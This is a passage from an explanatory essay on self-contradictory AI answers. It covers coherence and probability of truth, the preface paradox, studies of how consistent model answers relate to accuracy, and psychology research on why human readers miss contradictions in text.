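P(all true) = a₀ ÷ (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here aᵢ is the probability, before any reports, that exactly *i* of the statements are false. x compares how likely a source is to report a statement when the statement is false versus when it is true, so a lower x means a better source. The table applies the formula to two sets of three statements.

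| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true if x = 0.1 | All true if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

Set B is more likely to be true if the sources are good, and set A is more likely to be true if they are poor. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other set is more likely to be true for some sources. Erik Olsson proved a related result for two witnesses who report exactly the same thing.

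Some dispute that these results make coherence useless as a guide to truth. Bovens and Hartmann themselves think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. Other critics say the comparisons should hold more things fixed, although holding enough fixed would make the link between coherence and truth trivial. Angere's computer simulations, also discussed in the encyclopedia entry, suggest that for almost all established measures, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one. That would make coherence a fallible sign of truth, which is probably all most people want from it.

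The impossibility result doesn't weaken the case against contradictory answers, because Bovens and Hartmann consider only sets of claims that could all be true. In a contradictory set, a₀, the prior probability that every claim is true, is zero, so the formula also gives a posterior probability of zero, however reliable the sources are.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for AI answers. One model writes both the main answer and the explanation, and the answer is part of its input when it writes the explanation. Bovens and Hartmann point out that sources acting in unison are no better than a single source. An explanation that agrees with the main answer is therefore much weaker evidence than a second witness would be.

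### The preface paradox

A long answer also raises the question of whether one contradiction should make the reader doubt the rest. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) discusses an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that the new book contains at least one. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

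This is less puzzling if belief comes in degrees. If a book contains 100 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The author should therefore expect at least one error while remaining confident of each statement.

Makinson tentatively proposed, in terms of plain belief, that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted an unwelcome consequence, which is that the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set, and nothing indicates which. Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the preface paradox*, objects that a simple method avoids the inconsistency, so the case doesn't show that holding inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

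Whichever side is right, the limit of *n* − 1 shows that the number of statements matters. If a reader knows only that one of 100 statements is false, the statements can still be 99% likely on average, but if the reader knows that one of two particular statements is false, the average for those two is at most 50%. A contradiction in a long AI report is like the second case, because it narrows the error down to a few sentences. The reader should doubt those sentences strongly, and the rest only as much as the contradiction suggests that the AI is error-prone in general.

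### Do more consistent models give more right answers?

For strong models, the absence of a contradiction is hardly any evidence that an answer is right. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 got 25.1% of the questions from Wang and colleagues wrong, but the checking software flagged only 0.14% of its answers for contradiction. Even if every flagged answer was wrong, more than 99% of the wrong answers had no flag. The software may have missed some contradictions, since this kind of checking is still unreliable. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested scored 77% at it, where guessing would score 50%. But the software would have to have missed a huge number of contradictions to change the conclusion.

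Most research on consistency instead measures whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. The table compares overall accuracy with accuracy when the answers agreed, which means on all 32 wordings for birth dates and at least 80% of the time for science.

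| Model and task | Right overall | Right when answers agreed | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (July 2023), birth dates | 54.4% | 90.8% | × 8 |
| GPT-4.1, science | 48% | 52% | × 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, science | 63% | 80% | × 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, science | 58% | 64% | × 1.3 |

Agreement among a model's answers was a strong sign that a birth date was correct but a weak sign that a science answer was. One likely reason is that a model that doesn't know a date can produce thousands of different dates, while a multiple-choice question has only three wrong options. A misconception can also lead a model to the same wrong option every time. The Claude figures come from only 48 questions with ten answers each, and Ding warns that a few of the science questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

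Asking a different company's chatbot doesn't fully solve this. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their errors are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Lewis's argument about witnesses implies.

Reasoning makes models more accurate, but it also makes their remaining mistakes more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. On one set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the models were usually wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. A reader is better off with a reasoning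 model, but repeating a question is less likely to reveal its mistakes.

The same pattern appears in models that are nearly always right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested leading models five times on each of 77 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 got 97.4% right, and the leading models' few errors were identical on all five attempts. In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on standard tests.

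A contradiction inside a reasoning trace can be a good sign. *Know When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes contradictions that a model flags and resolves from errors that it flags but doesn't fix. A new training method raised the average number of contradictions per trace from 0.85 to 0.96, while accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.4%. The researchers found that contradictions were mostly resolved in the newly trained model's correct traces and mostly unresolved in the comparison model's wrong traces. A contradiction that remains in the final answer is therefore more worrying than one the model has visibly corrected.

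### When to keep the answer

Whether to act on an answer depends on the stakes as well as the probability that it is right. If acting on a wrong answer would do four times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, acting is worthwhile above 80% confidence. If it would do nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. The reader in the example, whose confidence fell from 95% to 83%, could reasonably act on the answer in the first case but should check it in the second.

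Keeping the answer is also reasonable when the contradiction concerns a detail that the main answer doesn't need, when the reader has good independent evidence for the answer, or when it is the best guess available. A birth date that is 40% likely to be right may still be far more likely than any other date, though the reader shouldn't present it as established.

Keeping the main answer is a mistake when the details refute it and the reader has no better evidence for it. Anyone who noticed the contradiction in the Brazil answer was in this position, and they could submit "no" without finding a replacement.

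## How often do readers miss contradictions in ordinary text?

Since the late 1970s, psychologists have planted contradictions in short, human-written passages and counted how many of them readers find. Adults typically miss between a third and a half, even when they know to look for them.

### The illusion of knowing

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked 94 psychology students to search for contradictions in short texts about the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. An experimenter first read a practice text aloud and explained the two contradictions in it. Each student then read three texts, two of them self-contradictory, and could reread them freely. To get credit for a contradiction, students had to write down the numbers of both sentences and explain how they conflicted. They also rated their understanding of each text from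 1 to 4.

The two conflicting sentences were always the last two. In "Media Politics", the second-to-last sentence reports "frequent fluctuations in candidate preference" among voters. In one version, the last sentence claims that confusion "may explain this stability in the opinions of the electorate". In another, it says that confusion keeps citizens out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions".

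The wording affects whether the reader looks back. "This stability" treats the stability as something the text has already mentioned, which psychologists call given information. A reader who looks for the earlier mention finds fluctuations instead. "Thus stabilizing" presents the stability as new information, so the reader has no reason to look back.

The researchers also varied the length of the text. Half of the students read only the final paragraph, which is about 70 words long in "Media Politics". The other half read two introductory paragraphs first, about 210 words in total. The conflicting sentences were side by side in both versions, but the longer one gave readers more ideas to connect the last sentence to, and only one of them was the idea it contradicted.

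| Length | Conflicting point worded as | Missed | Missed, with understanding rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| One paragraph | New | 31.9% | 14.9% |
| Three paragraphs | Given | 36.2% | 23.4% |
| Three paragraphs | New | 61.7% | 51.1% |

The last column shows what Glenberg and colleagues called the illusion of knowing, which is missing the contradiction while claiming to have understood the text well. Students gave their understanding one of the two highest ratings in 80% of the cases where they found the contradiction and 68% of the cases where they missed it, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found it.

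Of the 47 students who read the long texts, 18 never had the illusion, 23 had it once and 6 had it twice. That is close to what chance would produce if every student ran the same risk each time, so a careless minority doesn't seem to explain the result. The students also weren't reluctant to report problems, since 15% to 19% of them reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of a text that had none.

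The effect of wording is less certain than the effect of length, because the "new" versions differed in other ways too. In the text about the Black Death, the plague leaves landlords with far fewer serfs to work for them. In the "new" ending, it increases the number of available workers by breaking the bond between serfs and lords. A reader could reasonably see no conflict, since a smaller population might still include more people free to change employers.

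The paper also contains a contradiction that was not corrected before publication. The summary at the end of its results states that wording the conflicting point as given information made the illusion more common, but the abstract and the data show the opposite.

### Readers who expect nothing wrong

The students in that experiment were looking for contradictions, but people who ask a chatbot a question usually aren't. *Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader* (Baker, 1989) describes a 1979 study in which Baker gave college students six passages, each with a planted problem. The problems were contradictions, ambiguous references, or connecting words that didn't fit the logic. The students weren't warned about them and expected only questions about the content.

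Afterwards, Baker told the readers about the problems and let them reread the passages. They found 38% of the problems and said they had noticed fewer than a quarter of those on first reading, which is fewer than one in ten of all the problems. The figure for contradictions alone might be different.

Some students who missed a contradiction had been paying attention. They had either worked out an interpretation that made sense of the passage or decided that the problem was too trivial to resolve. Someone who reads an AI answer this way may notice something odd without thinking of it as a contradiction.

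Baker and Anderson (1981) studied contradictions in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*. Ninety students read three history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, and could go back within a paragraph. The researchers created each contradiction by changing a single word. In a passage about early Muslim society, one sentence states that all the industries were privately owned, and the next attributes the textile industry's wealth to government ownership. Another version of the paragraph first describes a society of great poverty, then describes its extensive trade, successful industries and flourishing farms.

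The students took longer to read a sentence with a contradictory detail, averaging 9.2 seconds compared with 6.3 seconds for the same sentence in an unaltered passage. But when the researchers showed them the paragraphs again and asked which sentence was inconsistent, they picked the right one for only 66% of the contradictions about a main point and 62% of those about a detail. About 64% of the students who succeeded said they had noticed the problem while reading, which means students had noticed roughly 40% of all the contradictions by then.

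Half of the students had been warned before they started and told to evaluate each paragraph for inconsistencies. The warning did not change how long they read, how often they looked back or how many contradictions they found. Baker and Anderson suggest that all the students were already reading carefully because they expected a test.

The students also answered multiple-choice questions about the contradictory points, such as who owned the textile industry. Most gave a definite answer even though the paragraph contradicted itself. More than 40% chose the answer that matched the altered word, and about a third chose the one that matched the rest of the paragraph. Only 16% to 18% chose the option saying that the paragraph didn't provide an answer, hardly more than the 7% to 12% who chose it when the point was consistent. The researchers thought the wording of that option might have been too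 vague.

False alarms were also common. In the main experiment, students picked out a sentence in 32% of the paragraphs that had no contradiction. In a follow-up, 36 students at another university had to explain their choices, and they picked out a sentence in 73% of such paragraphs. Many objected to claims they believed were untrue, such as the presence of serfs in early Muslim society. The explanations also showed that nearly everyone who chose the right sentence had understood the planted contradiction rather than guessed.

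### Slowing down without noticing

Readers who slow down at a contradiction may not be aware of it. The delay may come from validation, the largely automatic check of new text against earlier text and what the reader knows.

In *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023), people asked to judge whether sentences were consistent with a text overlooked almost half of the contradictions. When people just read texts with the same contradictions at their own pace, they slowed down at the contradictory sentence and again at the one after it.

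The researchers then turned the critical sentences into direct questions. People now did about as well on the contradictory versions as on the consistent ones. They evidently remembered the earlier fact and could use it when asked, so forgetting is unlikely to explain why so many had accepted the contradictory sentences.

*Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) reports three preregistered online experiments that repeated the judgement task. In one story, two elderly men walking in a park watch other men playing a card game. After about 70 words on other things, one of the two wants to go back to the chess game. Participants first saw an example of a contradiction, then judged whether each sentence of each story was consistent with everything before it.

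Frick and Schüler added a drawing of the card game to some versions to test whether pictures would make the contradictions more noticeable. In the second and third experiments, other versions mentioned only a "game" in the text and showed the cards only in the drawing. The table shows the share of contradictions that participants missed, by where the earlier fact appeared.

| Experiment | Participants | In the text | In text and picture | Only in the picture |
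|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 44% | 42% | not tested |
| 2 | 276 | 38% | 39% | 58% |
| 3 | 233 | 35% | 32% | 44% |

Pictures did not significantly change how often people missed contradictions within the text. People missed more when the earlier fact was only in the picture. Before the third experiment, the researchers added an example of a conflict between picture and text to the instructions, which may be why the miss rate was lower than in the second. The paper's abstract states that participants overlooked 40% or more of the contradictions in every experiment, but for contradictions within the text this is true only of the first.

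Even the apparent detection rates of 42% and 56% for picture conflicts are probably too high. When a story mentioned only a "game" and had no picture, nothing ruled out chess, but participants still judged about a quarter of the later sentences inconsistent. They may have objected to a detail that the story hadn't introduced. False alarms were much rarer in the first experiment, at 4% to 5%, because the consistent stories had already mentioned chess.

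Participants rarely seem to have assumed that the men played both games, which would have made "consistent" a sensible judgement. In the first two experiments, Frick and Schüler asked afterwards which game the story had mentioned, and people chose "both" for only 9% to 16% of the contradictory stories. They usually chose the game they had read about first.

Inattention can explain only part of the result, since the researchers had already removed people who did badly on questions about the stories. Seven of the 180 people in the first experiment judged every sentence consistent, and leaving them out would lower the miss rate by only about two percentage points. A few people may have noticed the problem one sentence late, since participants judged the following sentence inconsistent in 4% to 5% of the contradictory stories, compared with 1% of the consistent ones.

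### What makes a contradiction easier to notice

Baker describes a 1984 experiment in which high-school chemistry students searched science texts for contradictions. They missed more when the two conflicting statements were in different paragraphs, when the second statement used different words from the first, and when the conflict was implied.

But readers can miss a contradiction even when the two statements are close together. Glenberg and colleagues' students missed 62% of the contradictions between neighbouring sentences when the text was long and the conflicting point was worded as new information. Frick and Schüler's participants missed far fewer, although the statements in their stories were at least 70 words apart. The studies used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but a plain conflict between chess and cards may be easier to notice than an abstract one about political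 opinion, even when the statements are further apart.

Contradictions that depend on an inference seem to be the hardest to notice. Before their main experiment, Glenberg and colleagues tried out a 1,600-word text about visual perception, in which a late sentence contradicted something the earlier text implied but never stated. They didn't warn readers about the contradiction. In the second of two trials, 95% of readers were confident they had understood the contradictory passage, and nobody mentioned the contradiction when interviewers asked about it afterwards.

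A warning helps more when it tells readers what kind of problem to look for. In a 1985 study by Baker, college students read that Ronald Reagan had invited legislators to his home when he was governor of Montana. Most of the students knew that he had been governor of California. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, report that only 24% of students noticed anything wrong when told to underline whatever was hard to understand, compared with 51% when the instructions mentioned facts that conflicted with what they knew.

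The reader's goal can make an even bigger difference. In a 1981 experiment that Baker's review also covers, Tikhomirov and Klochko gave 45 people, including physics students and lecturers, a story with events that break the laws of physics, such as rivers flowing up mountains. When the readers checked the story's grammar, one of them reported an impossible event. When they read it aloud to retell it later, two did. When they were told to look for such events, the detection rate rose to 84%.

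This seems to conflict with Baker and Anderson's finding that a warning made no difference. The reason may be that their students were already comparing sentences closely to prepare for a test, whereas someone checking grammar doesn't need to picture which way a river flows. A 1987 eye-tracking study fits this explanation. Warned and unwarned readers both changed how they read when they first reached a contradiction, but the warned readers went back over the text more often afterwards. Even so, they reported only 47% of the contradictions.

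Readers can also miss an error when they know the fact that exposes it. The errors about Reagan and the rivers show this, although they conflict with what readers know rather than with another sentence, so they aren't strictly contradictions. In Baker and Wagner's own experiment, 63 students searched short paragraphs for false facts, and the researchers didn't count errors about facts that a student turned out not to know. The students caught 80% of the errors in the main part of a sentence but only 69% of those in an aside, such as the claim that the liver is "an organ found only in humans".

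The result for asides looks like the opposite of what Glenberg and colleagues found, because an aside also presents its content as already settled. Baker and Wagner explain the difference by noting that "this stability" makes readers compare it with an earlier sentence, where they find the conflict. An aside about the liver doesn't refer to anything earlier, so readers have less reason to question it.

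Readers also differ in how well they spot contradictions. In Baker's 1985 study, students with low scores on a verbal test were more likely than high scorers to report no contradictions. Older children are better than younger ones at checking their own understanding. There is much less evidence about older adults because most of these experiments used students, and Frick and Schüler recruited only people aged 18 to 35.

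### Should short AI answers be easier to check?

People might do better with a chatbot's answer, because it is usually short and stays on the screen. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 69% of readers reported an error in AI reasoning that contained a planted contradiction. In Frick and Schüler's first experiment, participants caught 57% of the contradictions. Part of the difference comes from false alarms, which were more common among Park and colleagues' readers. Correcting both studies for false alarms in the same way gives about 63% and 55%.

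Differences between the tasks could easily explain the remaining gap. Park and colleagues' readers each judged a single piece of reasoning, while Frick and Schüler's participants each made about 310 judgements, only ten of them on contradictory sentences. People may stop reading closely when contradictions are so rare. Park and colleagues also rewrote a sentence that mattered for the verdict, while a card game in a park is easy to dismiss. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that contradictions are easier to spot in AI text.

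Readers may miss contradictions even in short answers. The two versions of "Media Politics" cover nearly the same range of lengths as ChatGPT's ordinary answers to Kim and colleagues' questions, and Frick and Schüler's stories averaged about 190 words.

Chatbot users probably have the main answer in mind while reading the rest, since they asked the question, and this helps them notice contradictions. But the details that follow usually resemble the "new" wording used by Glenberg and colleagues. The Brazil answer presents the population figures as new facts, without referring back to "more than two thirds". The contradiction should therefore be fairly easy to miss, though this is an inference from a few human-written texts, not from tests on AI answers.

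Everyday conditions are also less favourable for noticing contradictions than those in most of these experiments. Few people read a chatbot's answer as if they were studying for a test, and any warning they see tends to be as general as the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

The older experiments also suggest a rough figure for how many participants noticed the contradictions, which that experiment did not establish. Baker and Anderson's students said they had spotted about 40% of contradictions while reading. If 40% of participants noticed the contradictions, then by the earlier calculation, about half of those who noticed would still have adopted the wrong answer.

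## What happens in a reader's mind when two statements conflict?

To detect a contradiction, a reader has to take in the first statement, recall it on reaching the second, compare the two and become aware that they clash. The reader can miss the contradiction at any of these steps. Clearer wording might help someone who never took in the first statement, but it would do little for someone who remembers both and never thinks of them together.

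### Storing the statements and comparing them

*What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* (Vosniadou, Pearson and Rogers, 1988) examines whether children miss contradictions because they remember the statements poorly or because they have trouble comparing them. In the first experiment, 80 children in the first, third and fifth grades looked for mistakes in stories. They found it harder to spot a conflict between two statements about an unfamiliar subject than a conflict with a familiar fact. This difference disappeared in a second experiment with 30 children, where the subjects were equally familiar. In both experiments, failures to detect a mistake were associated more with incomplete recall of the conflicting information than with trouble comparing it. The researchers concluded that the children mainly struggled to form an accurate memory of what they had read.

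By contrast, an earlier set of studies, Markman's *Realizing That You Don't Understand* (1979), found that even 12-year-olds judged a sizeable share of essays with seemingly obvious contradictions to be comprehensible. The children could recall the information when prompted and could draw the necessary inferences.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers tested memory. A prompt can bring back a fact that a child wouldn't have thought of alone, but during reading the only prompt is the text. Poor recall could also result from missing the contradiction, since people who notice one think about both statements and probably remember them better. Like Markman's children, the adults Singer and colleagues tested could usually supply the earlier fact when asked directly.

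In *Readers’ Behavior during a Monitoring Task in English as a Foreign Language*, Calvo Valiente, Gómez López and colleagues (2024) came closer to recording how readers compare two conflicting statements. They gave 169 Spanish trainee teachers a short science text in English and asked them to write down anything that made it hard to understand. The text about the greenhouse effect said early on that the Earth would be extremely cold without it. Six sentences later, it said that the effect must disappear completely to make the planet more habitable. Clicking on a sentence revealed it and hid all the others, so the software recorded the order in which participants read them.

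Only 71 participants (42%) reported the contradiction. All 71 had at some point moved from one of the conflicting sentences to the other and spent most of that stretch of reading on those two. Of the 98 who didn't report it, 91 had never done this, although everyone had read every sentence at least once at their normal pace or slower. These 91 seem to have missed the contradiction because they didn't compare the two sentences. However, moving between the sentences may be a result of noticing as much as a cause, since a reader who already suspects a contradiction will go back to check.

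Some participants may also not have understood the sentences well enough to compare them. Among those with the most basic English, 12.5% reported the contradiction, compared with about 60% of those at an intermediate level or above. In an earlier study that Calvo Valiente and colleagues describe, trainee teachers found 78% of the planted inconsistencies in Spanish texts and 33% in English ones. Someone working out what each sentence means has less capacity left to relate it to the others.

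### How a strong gist can push out a detail

In 1988, the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed the construction-integration model, named after its two stages. It shows how a reader can take in both statements and still lose one. Richter and Singer illustrate the model in *Discourse updating* with the sentence "The turtle ate lettuce".

In the construction stage, the reader builds a loose network of ideas. It contains what the sentence says, generalisations such as "the turtle was feeding", and links to the text so far. It also contains associations, some useful (turtles are herbivores) and some not (turtles walk slowly).

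In the integration stage, activation spreads repeatedly along the links until the pattern stops changing. Ideas with many links become more active, while those with few links fade. The reader keeps a handful of the most active ideas in working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and the cycle starts again with the next piece of text.

A text about a woman called Mary, based on a story that psychologists have often used, shows what this means for a contradiction. The network has three statements:

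- Mary is a vegetarian.
- Mary is in a restaurant.
- Mary orders a cheeseburger.

Suppose the restaurant has a link of strength 1 to each of the other two statements, because Mary is the person in it and people order food there. The vegetarian and cheeseburger statements conflict, so the link between them is −0.5. Each statement also has a weight that reflects how important the reader thinks it is. All three start with an activation of 1, and in every round:

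new activation = (own weight × own activation) + (link × activation of each linked statement)

Any negative result becomes zero. If the reader gives "vegetarian" a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the first round produces 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5 for "vegetarian", 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the restaurant, and 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 for the cheeseburger. Only the proportions matter, and the table shows where they settle for three weights.

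| Weight of "vegetarian" | Vegetarian | Restaurant | Cheeseburger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 3 | 71% | 29% | 0% |

With equal weights, both conflicting statements stay active, so the reader can compare them. When the vegetarian has a weight of 3, the cheeseburger falls to zero in the sixth round and stays there, leaving the reader with a coherent picture of a vegetarian in a restaurant. These weights are made up, and the network is far smaller than a real one, but it shows that a detail can vanish even when the reader's eyesight, vocabulary and logic are working properly. The outcome doesn't depend on which statement is true. If the reader had given the extra weight to the cheeseburger, the vegetarian would have disappeared instead.

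*Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (Otero and Kintsch, 1992) used the model to explain why people miss contradictions. Participants read brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later tried to recall them. Many didn't notice the contradiction. These people often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither. Others remembered both but explained the contradiction away.

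Otero and Kintsch reproduced this pattern in the simulation by exaggerating the weight of important statements. They see the people who missed the contradiction as ordinary readers with too much faith in their own interpretation of the text or in their prior beliefs. All readers give some ideas more weight than others, and would understand very little otherwise.

The recall results fit this account well but don't prove it, because a statement would also be missing from recall if the reader never stored it, or stored it and then forgot it. The explanations are also ambiguous. Some people may have reconciled the statements while reading, as some of Baker's students did, and others may have made up an explanation when they had to recall a passage that no longer made sense. Reconciling two statements while reading requires comparing them, so it is a different failure from losing one of them.

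### The automatic check

In the simplest version of Kintsch's model, a reader slows down at a conflicting statement because it is hard to fit into the network. People take longer to read that Mary orders a cheeseburger if the story has described her as a vegetarian than if it has said she loves junk food. Richter and Singer report that readers slow down even when the story says she used to be a vegetarian but no longer is. The old fact is still in memory, and reading about the cheeseburger brings it to mind. The delay disappears if the story gives a reason for the change, such as advice from her doctor.

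The automatic check, or validation, may create a tendency to answer "no" to a false statement, as well as difficulty in fitting ideas together. *The Role of Validation in Integrating Multiple Perspectives* (Richter, Münchow and Abendroth, 2020) describes experiments in which people saw sentences one word at a time, at about three words a second. The sequence stopped at a word, and the participants had to do a task unrelated to its meaning, such as saying whether it was spelled correctly. They were slower to answer "yes" at the end of "Computers have emotions" than at the end of "Libraries have books". The falsehood seems to have prompted a "no" that interfered with answering "yes", even though nobody had asked whether the sentence was true.

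The same thing happened with a sentence that was implausible only because of its context. After reading that Frank has a broken leg, people had more trouble answering "yes" when the next sentence said he called the plumber than when it said he called the doctor. This is closer to a contradiction within a text, though people had read the first fact just one sentence earlier and the situation was familiar. Most of the evidence for automatic checking comes from simple material like this, so it may not apply to a paragraph of unfamiliar figures.

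Readers may detect an inconsistency without becoming aware of it. Zabrucky and Ratner (1986), in *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, filmed children aged about 9 and 12 as they read stories one sentence at a time. Both age groups slowed down at the inconsistent sentences, but the older children were more likely to look back at them and to report the problem afterwards.

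The results from Calvo Valiente and colleagues may be only superficially similar. About 70% of the participants who didn't report the contradiction had slowed down sharply at least once on one of the two conflicting sentences. Many of them would probably have done so even without a contradiction, because they were reading in a foreign language and read each sentence about four times on average.

### When the reader moves on

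O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val model (resonance, integration and validation) describes the timing of the check. In resonance, the words on the page activate related memories from earlier in the text and from general knowledge. Once enough memories are active, integration begins to connect them with the new sentence. Once the connections are strong enough, validation begins to check the result against what the reader remembers. The processes overlap, and all three run to completion.

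Readers can move on before they finish validation, the process of checking new text against what they remember. They do so when the text makes enough sense for their purposes, a point that O'Brien and Cook call the coherence threshold. Someone with a low threshold may already be reading the next sentence when validation detects a problem with the last one. That would explain why Singer and colleagues' readers slowed down at the contradictory sentence and again at the one after it. It also suggests that people who skim can register a conflict too late to know what caused it, though this is an inference from O'Brien and Cook's model.

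A reader's coherence threshold can change. O'Brien, Mills and Sonia report in *Text-Based Manipulation of the Coherence Threshold* that earlier researchers had raised and lowered it by making the reader's task more or less demanding. According to *Shifting the Coherence Threshold* (2020), disruptions in the text can also move it.

Richter and Maier's two-step model describes what readers do after the check. In the automatic, low-effort first step, the reader activates, integrates and validates information much as in RI-Val. In the optional second step, the reader stops to think about the conflict and searches memory or other sources for a way to settle it. Richter and colleagues argue that people only do this if they want to know what is true and have the time, working memory and background knowledge to find out. Someone memorising a text for a test has less reason to do so.

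Richter and Maier designed their model for people reading several texts on a disputed question, such as the causes of global warming, though they think it also applies to a single text. In the model's first step, people reading about such questions check new claims against what they believe as well as what they know. They process a claim less deeply if it fails this check. In one study that Richter and colleagues describe, students read six texts with differing views on whether mobile phones are a health risk. Most then wrote essays that gave reasons only for their own position.

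Many of the wrong AI answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment matched what people already thought. If a reader believes that most South Americans live in Brazil, a wrong "yes" will pass the automatic check, and any figures that seem out of place will be the ones that contradict it. The reader may then give those figures less attention, even though they are the part of the answer most worth reading. Nobody has tested this with contradictory AI answers.

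### What evidence separates the models?

The three models overlap, and most results fit more than one of them. The spelling experiments are the best evidence that Kintsch's two stages aren't enough. A sentence that was only hard to integrate might slow people down in general, but it wouldn't obviously make them lean towards "no".

Choosing between RI-Val and the two-step model is harder because both include an automatic check, but they make different predictions about careful readers. If RI-Val is right, careful readers just have a higher coherence threshold, so they should stay longer on the contradictory sentence before moving on. If the two-step model is right, all readers should react in much the same way at first, and only the careful ones should do something more.

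The 1987 eye-tracking study that Baker reviewed fits the second prediction better, because the unwarned readers also reacted at first but went back less often. The children in Zabrucky and Ratner's study showed a similar pattern. Both age groups slowed down, and the older children looked back more. Neither study was designed to compare these models, which didn't exist yet. Both models could be right, since a reader can have a threshold for moving on and still decide to turn back later.

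There is better evidence that the reader's purpose affects the effortful part. Richter and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to write an argument from several texts understood the texts better than people who had to write a summary or a story. But the experiment measured general understanding, not whether people noticed contradictions.

### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

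When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this effect in 1981, and psychologists call it the Moses illusion. It is the best-known example of knowledge neglect, the failure to use something you know when it is relevant.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that Erickson and Mattson warned their participants that some questions might be impossible to answer. People still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts. The illusion disappeared when the question named Richard Nixon instead of Moses.

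Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, go through four explanations:

- **People notice the mistake but politely ignore it.** In that case, finding mistakes should be easier than overlooking them. Participants were in fact slower and made more errors when they had to catch the mistakes than when they only had to answer the gist of the question.
- **People don't read the wrong word properly.** They should then spend less time on "Moses" when they miss the mistake. If anything, they spent more.
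- **People can't retrieve the right fact.** Studying the facts beforehand made participants faster and more knowledgeable, but no better at catching the mistakes.
- **People accept a partial match.** They compare the question with what they remember, and a close enough fit is good enough. Moses is a biblical figure, so he fits a question about the ark, and Nixon doesn't.

The researchers favour partial matching because it is the only explanation left. Elimination is reliable only if they considered every possible explanation, but the contrast between Moses and Nixon also supports partial matching directly.

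Laziness doesn't seem to explain much either. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered "can't say" as one of four options on every question, and 98 students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the distorted questions. Some of these students may not have known the facts, since a separate group got only about 70% of them right. In later experiments, letting people win or lose money on their answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

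Making the important word stand out doesn't clearly help either. Kamas and colleagues had students study the correct facts, with one word in capitals, before answering questions. The students fell for 24% of the distorted questions after studying "NOAH took two animals" and 33% after "Noah took TWO animals". But when the researchers also counted how often students rejected good questions, the students were about equally able to tell good questions from bad in both cases. Capitalizing the name seems to have made them more willing to object without improving their judgment of when to do so.

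The Moses illusion differs from a contradiction within a text because only one of the conflicting claims is on the page. The other is in the reader's memory, so someone who has never heard of Noah can't catch the mistake, however often they reread the question. When both claims are in the text, a reader can notice the conflict without knowing which is right, and can reread them to check.

Partial matching could still explain some missed contradictions. In Frick and Schüler's story about the men in the park, cards and chess are both quiet games played sitting down, so a reader who remembers roughly what happened has no reason to object. If the men had wanted to go back to a swimming race, more people would probably have noticed.

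### Following one AI answer through the steps

Nobody has recorded reading times or eye movements for the Brazil answer, with its "yes" and two population figures, so the evidence for each step comes from studies of other texts.

| What the reader has to do | How well researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Store "more than two thirds" | Tested with children by Vosniadou and colleagues, who linked failures to incomplete recall |
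| Think of it again at the population figures | Tested for simple facts such as Mary's diet, but only inferred for a fraction |
| Work out that 213 million is about half of 430 million | Inferred, though Markman's children missed more contradictions that were only implied |
| Compare a half with two thirds | Partly tested by Calvo Valiente and colleagues, who recorded rereading |
| Realise that the answer contradicts itself | Tested by Zabrucky and Ratner, whose younger readers slowed down but reported fewer problems |

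The first step should be fairly easy here, because the reader has just asked the question. Most people probably miss the contradiction at the calculation step. The automatic check compares a new statement with whatever the reader has in mind, and no two statements in this answer conflict directly. The conflict appears only when the reader divides one number by the other, and none of the three models includes a process that would do this automatically.

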